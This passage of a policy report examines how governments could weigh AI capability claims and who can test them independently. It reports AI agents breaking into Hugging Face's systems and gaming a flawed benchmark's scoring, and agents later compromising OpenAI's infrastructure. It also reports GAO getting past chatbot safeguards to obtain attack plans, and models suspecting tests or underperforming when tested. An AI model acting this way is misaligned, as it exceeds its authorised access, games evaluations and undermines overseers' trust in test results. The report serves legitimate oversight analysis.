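Policies can also outlast the event that prompted them. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine traces part of the rivalry between the US and China to AlphaGo, a Google program that beat a leading Go player in 2016 and the world's top-ranked player in 2017. Two months after the second match, China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A US national commission later cited the Go result as a shock to other nations and recommended heavy spending on American chip factories. Congress approved $52 billion in subsidies for them in 2022. Boine thinks stories about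 a new cold war drove these decisions more than sober assessments of the technology did. The causal link is weak, since many countries were publishing AI strategies in 2017. Checking the claim would not have changed anything, because AlphaGo had won. Waiting would have helped only if officials had used the time to ask what a win at Go implied about AI's abilities in other areas.

The other main reason to wait is that early evidence tends to come from people with something to gain. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that some campaigners for AI safety are idealists, while others want rules that protect established companies from start-ups. The firm invests in start-ups, so it also has something to gain.

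Casado (2024), a venture capitalist, made the best-known demand for strong evidence before regulation. In *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, he argued that governments should write new rules for AI only once they understand its "marginal risk" compared with existing computer systems. He gave two examples of fears that had come to little. People had called OpenAI's GPT-2 too dangerous to release, yet much stronger models had since been in use for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape". Others had predicted that faked videos would skew the 2024 US election. Both are fair examples of false alarms, but the first proved a poor guide to later models. Within a year of the article, hackers were using Claude to break into organizations. "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" Casado said at an event that Fortune (2024) covered, adding that he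 should not be the one driving the conversation.

### What the academics asked for

Casado cited a group of academics in support, but they held a different position. In September 2024, days before the veto, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) wrote in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that the evidence should meet a high standard "if policymakers pursue highly committal policy". They did not define "highly committal". The condition still matters because they also favoured studying transparency requirements, a possible register of capable models, and an early-warning system combining laboratory tests with monitoring after release. Five of the seventeen authors later worked on the California report.

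The two sides also use "marginal risk" differently. The academics mean the additional risk from AI compared with existing tools such as search engines. Casado defines it as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy. A model that made ordinary hacking ten times cheaper would pose a large marginal risk by the academics' definition and arguably none by his.

Bommasani and colleagues also proposed a blueprint that would match possible events, such as a model reaching a specified capability, with policy responses chosen in advance. People who disagree about whether something will happen can still agree on what to do if it does. Developers already make similar "if-then" commitments. Under these commitments, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models had crossed a danger threshold.

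A16z has since moved somewhat closer to the academics. Its *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* suggests that a federal office could test models for abilities that threaten national security, so that policy follows "evidence, not headlines". But the roadmap also states that AI creates no net new risk in cybersecurity because it helps attackers and defenders alike, which is one of the claims such tests would need to check. It would have developers disclose facts such as a model's maker, release date, intended uses and languages, but no test results, so the disclosures would not help anyone check a capability claim.

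### The case against a high bar

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) agree that evidence is indispensable but object to postponing transparency rules for lack of evidence, since those rules would help produce it.

One argument for acting before a claim has been checked is that the existing evidence depends on who was able and willing to produce it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes, so other researchers could not learn from it. Some harms are also harder to measure. A tester can easily count openly racist statements, but not the subtler associations a model makes with different groups. A good safety record is also weak evidence that a failure won't happen later. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the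 launch that destroyed it.

Industry also pays for much of the research. Casper and colleagues cite work finding that a large majority of the computer science academics studied had received money from, or worked for, big technology companies. They add that five of the academic proposal's seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies, including Meta and Databricks. The proposal should have told readers about these ties, but they do not refute it, and its call for more transparency about AI models does not obviously favour the companies that build them.

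Developers have reasons both to overstate and to understate what their AI systems can do, so their evidence may be biased in either direction. Policymakers therefore have reason to distrust both alarming and reassuring claims, and to get better evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from "process" regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that limited knowledge can justify delaying substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, in order to learn more.

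They list 15 such policies. Governments would set up AI institutes and register the most advanced models. Developers would have to document each model's intended behaviour, risks, plans for reducing those risks, security, computing power and shutdown procedures. They would also monitor models after release, report serious incidents, label AI-generated content and commission independent risk assessments. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see redacted versions. Courts could compare one developer's documents with another's, and the law would protect whistleblowers.

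For capability claims, the independent assessments matter most, because they would have to state the tester's access, methods and findings. Most of the other documents would come from the developers, so they would give officials more of the kind of evidence they already have. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions that Casper and colleagues reviewed fully required independent assessments. They credited the EU with fully adopting nine of the fifteen policies, and the UK and US with fully adopting only one, a government AI institute. California has since adopted several of the others.

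Casper and colleagues call the cost of registering a few models unnecessarily "practically negligible". That is probably true for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. A16z worries that small companies can't afford to comply with broad disclosure rules, which is a reasonable objection to the longer list. Applying the rules only above a threshold of cost or computing power, as Casper and colleagues suggest, would exempt most start-ups.

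### Do the tobacco and fossil-fuel comparisons hold?

Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with earlier campaigns of delay. They quote three sources without naming them, namely a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965, members of Congress opposing SB 1047 in 2024, and the physicist Fred Singer arguing against drastic climate action in 1990. The quotations are hard to tell apart, which shows that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic. But a sincere critic of a false alarm would use the same words.

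The evidence on tobacco was also much stronger. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* dates a groundbreaking paper on smoking and lung cancer to 1939 and a major confirmation to 1950. By 1965, Congress also had the Surgeon General's 1964 report. The opponents of SB 1047 were mostly disputing forecasts. Tobacco companies also hid what they knew, whereas some AI companies publicize the dangers of their own products.

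Two other tactics of the tobacco companies are more relevant. *Beyond nutrition and physical activity* describes how the companies used a "sound science" programme in the 1980s and 1990s to try to influence the standard of proof. A 1989 planning document, described in *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, shows that tobacco companies knew voluntary agreements did not work and promoted them partly to prevent binding rules. AI companies may have better motives, but governments that rely on voluntary commitments should check whether the companies keep them.

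Fossil fuels are a closer comparison, because the product is useful and scientists predicted much of the harm before they could measure it. Those predictions gave researchers a reason to look for damage. But climate scientists had a physical theory linking emissions to warming, and nobody has a comparable theory linking a benchmark score to a successful attack on a bank. The comparison is therefore a stronger argument for starting to measure harm early than for any particular restriction.

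Another problem is that Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the warnings were right. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for cases in which the warnings were wrong. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless health or environmental regulation, and compared each with later scientific reviews. About a third involved real risks, and another third remained unresolved. In some of the others, regulators had never acted. Only four were confirmed false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

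This is good evidence that critics exaggerate the number of false alarms, but it doesn't show that only 4 in 88 precautionary rules are mistaken. The sample contained only disputed cases, and a case counted as a false alarm only if there was "high confidence" that the suspected risk was absent, which is hard to establish. Mistakes also sometimes did serious harm, as when the response to swine flu caused some deaths.

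### What is waiting worth?

A simple calculation shows when a test is worth the delay. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a developer says that its model has a dangerous ability, and officials think there is a 30% chance that this is true. Acting has a value of 100 if the claim is true and -20 if it is false, compared with zero for doing nothing.

Acting now = 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 20 = 30 − 14 = **16**

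Officials could instead wait for a test that is right 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and act only if the test supports the claim. The chance that the claim is true and passes is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the chance that it is false and passes is 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. The delay reduces the gain by a share L.

Waiting = 0.27 × 100 × (1 − L) − 0.07 × 20 = 27 × (1 − L) − 1.4

If the delay loses 10% of the gain, waiting is worth 22.9, compared with 16 for acting now. If it loses half, waiting is worth only 12.1. The two choices are equal when 27 × (1 − L) − 1.4 = 16, where L is the share of the gain lost to delay. Then 1 − L = 17.4 ÷ 27 = 0.644, so the break-even loss is about 36%.

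The test is valuable mainly because it prevents false alarms. It cuts the expected loss from false alarms from 14 to 1.4. It also misses one true claim in ten, but this lowers the expected gain only from 30 to 27.

Officials can also act now, order the test, and repeal the measure if the claim fails. Suppose repealing the measure at that point limits the loss from a false alarm to 5. If they repeal a justified measure, they keep only the gain from before the repeal.

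| Choice | Delay loses 10% of the gain | Delay loses half |
|---|---|---|
| Act now and never revisit | 16 | 16 |
| Wait for the test | 22.9 | 12.1 |
| Act now, repeal if the claim fails | 22.8 | 24.0 |

In this example, the reversible measure is almost as good as waiting when delay does little harm, and about twice as good when delay does a lot. That holds only if officials actually repeal it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which is about companies adopting AI, cites a warning that a choice made in stages has this kind of value only if the downside is limited and a real decision follows. An expiry date is therefore safer than a promise to review. The export controls of June 2026 ended after 18 days, but the public never learned what evidence that decision was based on.

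Climate economists have studied a similar trade-off. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and fast, irreversible damage favour early action. For AI, much depends on how a developer releases a model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, as Anthropic did within hours, but nobody can recall a model that the public has downloaded. A warning about a downloadable model is therefore more urgent before its release than after.

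### Matching the evidence to the measure

Acting is better than doing nothing when the probability that the claim is true exceeds C ÷ (G + C), where G is the gain from acting if the claim is true and C is the loss from acting if it is false. The next table applies this rule to three measures, again with invented numbers.

| Measure | Gain if true | Cost if false | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|---|
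| Require the developer to show officials its test logs | 20 | 1 | 5% |
| Restrict the model temporarily | 100 | 20 | 17% |
| Ban the model permanently | 100 | 200 | 67% |

A developer's specific and plausible statement might be enough to justify requiring the logs, which would also provide evidence for later decisions. Officials should want an outsider to have seen the underlying evidence before they impose a temporary restriction, and they should want independent replication and a comparison with tools that attackers already have before they impose a permanent ban.

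Casper and colleagues and Bommasani and colleagues both accept that strong measures may need strong evidence, and both want more disclosure. They differ mainly on whether legislators know enough to write disclosure rules now. Casper and colleagues have the better argument here, because a mistaken reporting rule does little harm and is fairly easy to repeal. Casado's 2024 position is the outlier because it sets the same high bar for every new rule. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) takes the middle position that governments should act on the best available evidence, state what is uncertain, and revise their controls as they learn more.

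### Where the calculation fails

The most serious problem is that people dispute the probability. Suppose that delay loses 20% of the gain and two officials agree on everything except how likely the claim is to be true. One puts the chance at 10%, which makes acting now worth −8 and waiting worth 5.4. The other puts it at 50%, which makes acting worth 40 and waiting 35. So the first official would wait and the second would act. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, go further and reject probability estimates for the risk from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to check them against.

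Officials can sometimes avoid the dispute by working out the probabilities at which the best choice changes. If the loss is again 20% and they could not repeal the measure, waiting is better than both acting now and doing nothing at any probability from about 3% to 39%. People whose estimates range from 5% to 35% could therefore agree to wait. If officials could repeal the measure on the terms in the earlier table, acting first would be better than waiting at probabilities above about 18%, so the same people might still disagree.

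Very large harms cause a different problem. If the gain from a justified ban were 10,000 instead of 100, the probability needed would fall from 67% to about 2%. Anyone could then justify almost any measure by describing a bad enough disaster. Some disasters would be that bad, so officials can't ignore such claims. But they should ask for evidence about the size of the harm as well as its probability.

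The calculation also assumes that someone will run the test and that it will be right 90% of the time. If nobody runs it, waiting is the same as doing nothing. Bengio and colleagues report that tests before release do not reliably predict what models do in use, and that models sometimes perform worse when tested.

Gans shows that the best policy depends heavily on how officials learn about harm. In his model, using AI brings a benefit b in each of two periods and, with probability μ, a harm d larger than b. Officials find out about the harm only through use, and δ is the weight they give to the second period. If they can withdraw the technology, full use is worthwhile when b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b is positive, or when μ is below (1 + δ)b ÷ (d + δb). (The 2024 draft prints d − δb, but its own payoff equation gives d + δb.) With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, this limit is 49%, compared with 33% if officials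 learned nothing from use. If they could never withdraw the technology, full use would be best only when μ was below 21%.

An early ban can prevent people from gathering the evidence that would show whether it was justified. This matters most for effects that appear only in ordinary use, such as changes in employment. Testers can study hacking in a laboratory before a model's public release, so delaying release is more reasonable when hacking is the concern. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) finds that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about its risks. Gans attributes the paper's support for delay to an assumption that society learns about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

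Finally, the 30% in the example depends partly on how governments respond to claims. If they restrict products whenever a claim is 30% likely to be true, companies have a reason to make more claims about their rivals and fewer about themselves. Officials would then have to lower their estimate for claims about rivals, and they would hear less from companies about their own products.

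## Who can test a capability claim independently?

Waiting for a test makes sense only if someone can run it soon and publish the result. At the end of 2026, the main candidates to run one are government laboratories in the UK and the US, outside assessors who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, and congressional auditors. To decide how far to rely on a tester, officials need to know what the tester saw, who paid for the work, how long it took, whether the tester was free to publish, and what the developer could redact or delay.

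### The government laboratories

The British government funds UK AISI, so the institute does not need money from developers. It also works fast, and published its results on Mythos Preview within ten days of Anthropic's announcement. But no British law requires developers to give the institute access to their models, so the company decides for each release. The institute did not test Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic released it in September, but it later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2.

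CAISI, its American counterpart, also depends on voluntary agreements and has published less. It has not published its findings on Mythos Preview. CAISI may well have praised Fable 5's safeguards, but the only report of that praise comes from Anthropic, the company being tested. The law firm Spencer Fane then described the safeguards as "independently validated" in *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*.

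The June executive order, which was supposed to make federal testing routine, gave agencies until 1 August to develop the classified benchmarking process and the 30-day early-access window. According to Spencer Fane, the deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. The benchmarks are classified, so agencies may have finished some of the work in secret.

In a letter on 3 August, five senators asked the administration which standards made a model a security risk, which agencies made that decision, and how a company could challenge a restriction. They also asked how officials would distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger, and requested an unclassified answer within 30 days. Spencer Fane calls the letter bipartisan, although all five senators it names are Democrats.

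The government has obtained cooperation mostly by asking for it, as when OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers. If the scheme works as written, the officials who see its results will know more than they did in April, but most legislators and the public will not, because the results will also be classified.

### METR inside Anthropic

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor whose access inside an AI company is similar to an employee's. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun working with this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the team's six members equipment and workspace. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place in the largest banks.

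The embedded team has better terms than earlier reviewers because Anthropic gave up the right to veto its publications, a right it held over the METR review published on 20 October. Anthropic can still require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, according to Dmytro Sizov's October 2026 article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. Anthropic's other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, have less access and narrower publication rights.

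METR began working at Anthropic in August and published its first findings made with a high level of access, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

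METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Even with desks in Anthropic's building, METR could not settle the number, and it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main measure, Anthropic's version of an index designed by Epoch AI, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

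The access did let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it wrote privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was defensible, especially because Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two.

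METR also disagreed with its host, Anthropic, on an important point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early-warning threshold already. Its decision to publish this suggests that it wasn't only trying to keep Anthropic happy.

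The public could check very little of this, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. METR also wrote that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which is far broader than the narrow categories announced in October. Older terms may have applied because the work began in August, but if the October terms applied, they were not narrow in practice.

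Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Financial auditors with comparable ties would probably have to step aside.

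Gyges wrote a month before Anthropic published the terms, but the terms do not answer the main point. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot make them leave. METR is well informed, but it is there at Anthropic's invitation. Its disagreements with Anthropic are therefore good evidence, while its agreement deserves a little more caution.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It announced agreements with METR; Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models; and Transluce and Goodfire, which develop ways to examine how models work. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays to publication.

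Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it when governments act within days. Even a complete finding may be useless for the decision to issue an emergency order if it arrives three weeks after the order.

With four assessors, one organization's blind spots or friendships should be less likely to decide the outcome. The agreed scopes could weaken that advantage, because groups answering different questions do not check one another's work. METR, a nonprofit, is also on both companies' lists. Much of the outside knowledge about these two leading developers now comes from METR, so an error in its methods could affect judgments about both.

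### A covert test of four chatbots

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, took the opposite approach and told the companies nothing. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it how people could misuse commercial AI tools. In spring 2026 its investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok by using them to plan terrorist attacks. Two of the tests involved explosives and two involved the electrical grid.

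GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots produced feasible information in under 12 hours. The prompts triggered safeguards in every case, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. GAO then checked the plans through its own research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Some details were wrong. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) mentions misplaced roads in one plan and high walls that would have hidden the targets in another.

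GAO tested in secret, an advantage none of the embedded evaluators has, so the companies could not prepare a special version, limit the questions or ask for a delay. It tested what an ordinary customer could get, which is the right test for a claim that a product's safeguards work.

The results are strong evidence that the safeguards could fail, but they give little indication of how often, because GAO ran only one test per chatbot. By the Wilson formula, one success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 21% to 100%. The tests also do not show which chatbot was safest, because the tasks differed and GAO did not disclose which model received which task.

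A single test also took a lot of work. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that one company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. The company classified a third of the responses as benign answers, a third as refusals and a third as redirections to something less harmful. By that count, few if any were openly harmful. The investigators may have assembled much of the plan from replies that each looked innocent, which would be hard to catch for a safeguard that checks each reply separately.

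GAO acknowledged that the information was not new but said the chatbots produced in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months. Its summary doesn't describe a second group doing the same job with a search engine. The time saved is therefore an estimate, though it is the most important figure for judging how much danger the chatbots add.

The companies' replies were mild:

- Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful material by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. It said it could not verify GAO's findings, and it disputed the comparison between models.
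- Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models.
- OpenAI welcomed the chance to respond and acknowledged that work remained.
- SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release.

All four companies said their products had improved since the tests, which is probably true but also unchecked. Anthropic's complaint about verification is also fair. GAO withheld its prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot repeat its test, just as they cannot repeat a company's.

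Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, promised that one of its first hearings would cover AI risks. She said in her statement that a terrorist could get a "concrete playbook" in less than 12 hours. GAO had cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience, and its investigators knew how to get around safeguards. GAO is a public auditor with no commercial stake in the findings, but Hassan's statement still omitted its caution on the day the report came out.

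### The inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test of hacking ability. Eight days later, the company agreed to let outsiders investigate. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published their findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

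The inquiry added to OpenAI's first account by establishing that about 1,200 agents were in contact with one another and roughly 700 took part in the attack. It also revised the likely motive. Spencer Fane, summarizing OpenAI's disclosure, says the models had identified Hugging Face as a likely place to find the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

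The third finding concerned the benchmark itself, ExploitGym. An estimated 30 to 40% of its target programs were impossible to exploit in the required way, which pushed agents towards cheating. OpenAI had also not implemented a check that the agents expected, so they could have earned full marks without doing the tasks. If this had happened unnoticed, OpenAI might have mistaken cheating for exceptional hacking skill. ExploitGym was among the benchmarks behind Mythos Preview's apparent lead in April. The inquiry is a good reason to ask how testers checked those scores, though it does not show that they were wrong.

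The investigators got more access than OpenAI first planned. They were due to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. For the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300.

They then tested whether the new set was complete by taking 100 random messages that the agents had exchanged and looking for the transcript each had come from. From this, they estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. An evaluator can use the same method whenever a company chooses the evidence, provided the company also hands over an independent list to sample from.

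### What the inquiry left out

OpenAI set the dates and agreed to seven questions. The investigators could not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how far the security breach went, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. OpenAI revealed in a conference talk that related activity had occurred in training since May and that agents had later compromised its infrastructure. Both were outside the inquiry's scope.

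The investigators also could not run the unreleased model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. There was so much data that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack. They warned that it made errors, tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and might have misled them without their noticing. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. METR takes no payment for such work, but few independent groups could afford to do it without a gift of that size.

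Commenters on the forum LessWrong, where the investigators also posted their findings, objected that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One argued that nobody should call the report independent, since OpenAI could redact it and decide whether to invite the same people back. That commenter wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the US agency that investigates plane crashes. Others replied that OpenAI had twice invited the team back for more data, and that the result was much better than a company report alone.

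Wijk and colleagues wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this had affected their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stood by their conclusions. The admission makes the report more trustworthy in one sense, but it also confirms that dependence on access can influence a report even without payment.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR says a full investigation would need: the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. METR also accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, which is sensible as long as the full investigation still takes place.

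### How Congress used it

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of Congress proposed a bill to let federal authorities halt AI models, without waiting for the inquiry. Six House members from both parties proposed another, which would require independent auditors accredited by the Commerce Department to check the security of the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). The following week, Senator Maria Cantwell cited the break-in at a hearing while arguing for federal testing, the Senate Commerce Committee reported.

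On 10 August, House Democrats sent OpenAI and Anthropic letters with 23 numbered questions. They also wanted the companies' chief executives to testify under oath, but *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that the minority party could not compel anyone to appear. Both the letters and the proposed testimony relied on the companies' own accounts.

METR's findings became useful in September. Axios reported on 10 September that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, had opened an investigation of OpenAI. He sent 16 questions, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wrote separately, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private briefing for senators, where Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators behind METR's findings, was due to speak, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a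 private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

On 30 September, METR's president testified at a hearing that Hawley chaired. Hawley said that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) told senators that policymakers needed reliable facts about what people had observed from AI systems. Painter was not one of the three investigators, but two of them worked for METR, so senators heard from someone outside OpenAI whose colleagues had examined its records.

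One number still changed between the August report and coverage of the Senate hearing. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports Painter as saying that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents, whereas the report gives "tens of thousands". The two sources agree on how many agents took part. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, also testified and called for independent evaluations throughout a model's development. Six weeks later, OpenAI made both witnesses' organizations embedded assessors, so their public criticism of the company had not disqualified them.

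### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Outside assessors depend on the company's employees as well as its management. METR spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in August and needed them to explain how the company had assembled its data.

On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

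The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The accounts do not fully conflict, since a company could approve of contact with an evaluator and still object to how an employee handled particular information. The effect on evaluators may be similar either way, because a researcher who is unsure which conversations are safe will probably say less, and an evaluator won't know what that person left out. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator would help, but the company would have to publish them so that outsiders could judge whether it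 had followed them.

### Models that recognize a test

Better access does not stop models from suspecting that they are being tested. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports on an evaluation in which a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered, in 96% of cases, that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model said it suspected a test more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic said this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

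The 96% figure measures how often the model considered the possibility, not how often it was sure or changed its behaviour. It would help to know how often the model considers the same possibility in ordinary use. If it does so nearly as often there, the suspicion may make little difference to how well the test predicts real behaviour.

A model's awareness that it is being tested weakens claims that it is safe or incapable much more than claims that it is dangerous. A model that fails may be holding back, but a working exploit shows the capability whether or not the model suspected a test. Awareness is also a bigger problem for tests of what a model tends to do than for tests of what it can do.

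Testers can tell that a model suspects it is being tested mainly because models write out their reasoning, and that may not last. Liu reports that Hobbhahn told senators researchers had already seen one OpenAI model reason in text that people could not fully understand. Embedded evaluators can partly avoid the problem by studying records of real work instead of staged tests. GAO's secrecy kept the companies from knowing about its test, but a chatbot could still have treated the prompts as a test.

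### Which of them could check a claim in time?

| Tester | Access | Who pays | Speed so far | Freedom to publish | Developer's power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Voluntary, sometimes before release | British government | 10 days for Mythos Preview | Publishes detailed results | Can refuse access |
| CAISI | Voluntary, sometimes before release | US government | Unclear | Published no findings on Mythos Preview or Fable 5 | Can refuse access |
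| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an employee's | METR takes no payment, but gets free use of models | 11 weeks at the company, with the first high-access assessment published a week later | Yes, without a veto | Can require redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within an agreed scope | METR takes no payment | Too new to judge | Yes | Can redact and request delays |
| METR's Hugging Face inquiry | Seven questions, no use of the main model | No payment, but about $400,000 in free credits | Four weeks | Yes | Could redact non-public information |
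| GAO | Public products only | US government | At least five months from test to release | Yes | Can only comment |

GAO is the most independent of these, but it is much too slow for an emergency. By the time it published, the companies had replaced the models it tested. It is better suited to checking every year or so whether safeguards work as companies say.

UK AISI has the best record of testing claims that a new model can do something dangerous. It published useful evidence ten days after the Mythos Preview announcement, too late for the meeting with the banks but more than six weeks before Trump signed the order. Its main weakness is that developers can refuse to let it test their models. The House bill on accredited auditors would address this for security audits in the United States, but auditors hired by a developer could still depend on that developer for future work.

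Embedded evaluators should be faster when the evidence is in a company's own records. They could confirm within days which version a company tested, how many attempts it made and how much people helped. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a much harder question, and the Hugging Face team had a first private report after two days on site. An embedded evaluator could have checked the "80-90%" figure in Anthropic's 2025 threat report before Congress began quoting it.

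None of the independent testers could have published anything in the day or so between Anthropic learning that officials were alarmed about Fable 5 and the shutdown. But the most useful test that weekend was to run Amazon's tasks on other companies' public models, which required no special access to Anthropic. CAISI or UK AISI could have done it if someone had given them the report and let them publish the results.

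## What rules of evidence could governments apply to capability claims?

Courts have rules about what evidence a jury may hear and how each side may challenge it. Governments have few such rules for capability claims, so an official can give a launch post, a phone call and a paper in *Nature* the same weight. Some rules of evidence could work in the first day or two after an announcement, before any tester has had time to publish, though they can't replace independent testing.

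### Facts that should come with every claim

The least demanding rule would make developers publish a few basic facts with each claim. Existing laws only partly do this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires a transparency report with each new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the report's basic contents, none of which require the developer to mention any tests: the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use.

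California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the results of their catastrophic-risk assessments and describe what part outside evaluators played, if any, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A company that already puts this information in a system card has met this requirement. But the requirement covers only catastrophic risks, so most claims about mathematics, coding or biology fall outside it.

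A more useful form would cover all five pieces of a claim, including the number of attempts, any human help and the margin of error. A developer has most of these facts when it writes the launch post, so filling in the form should take hours at most, and a legislator's assistant could read it in five minutes.

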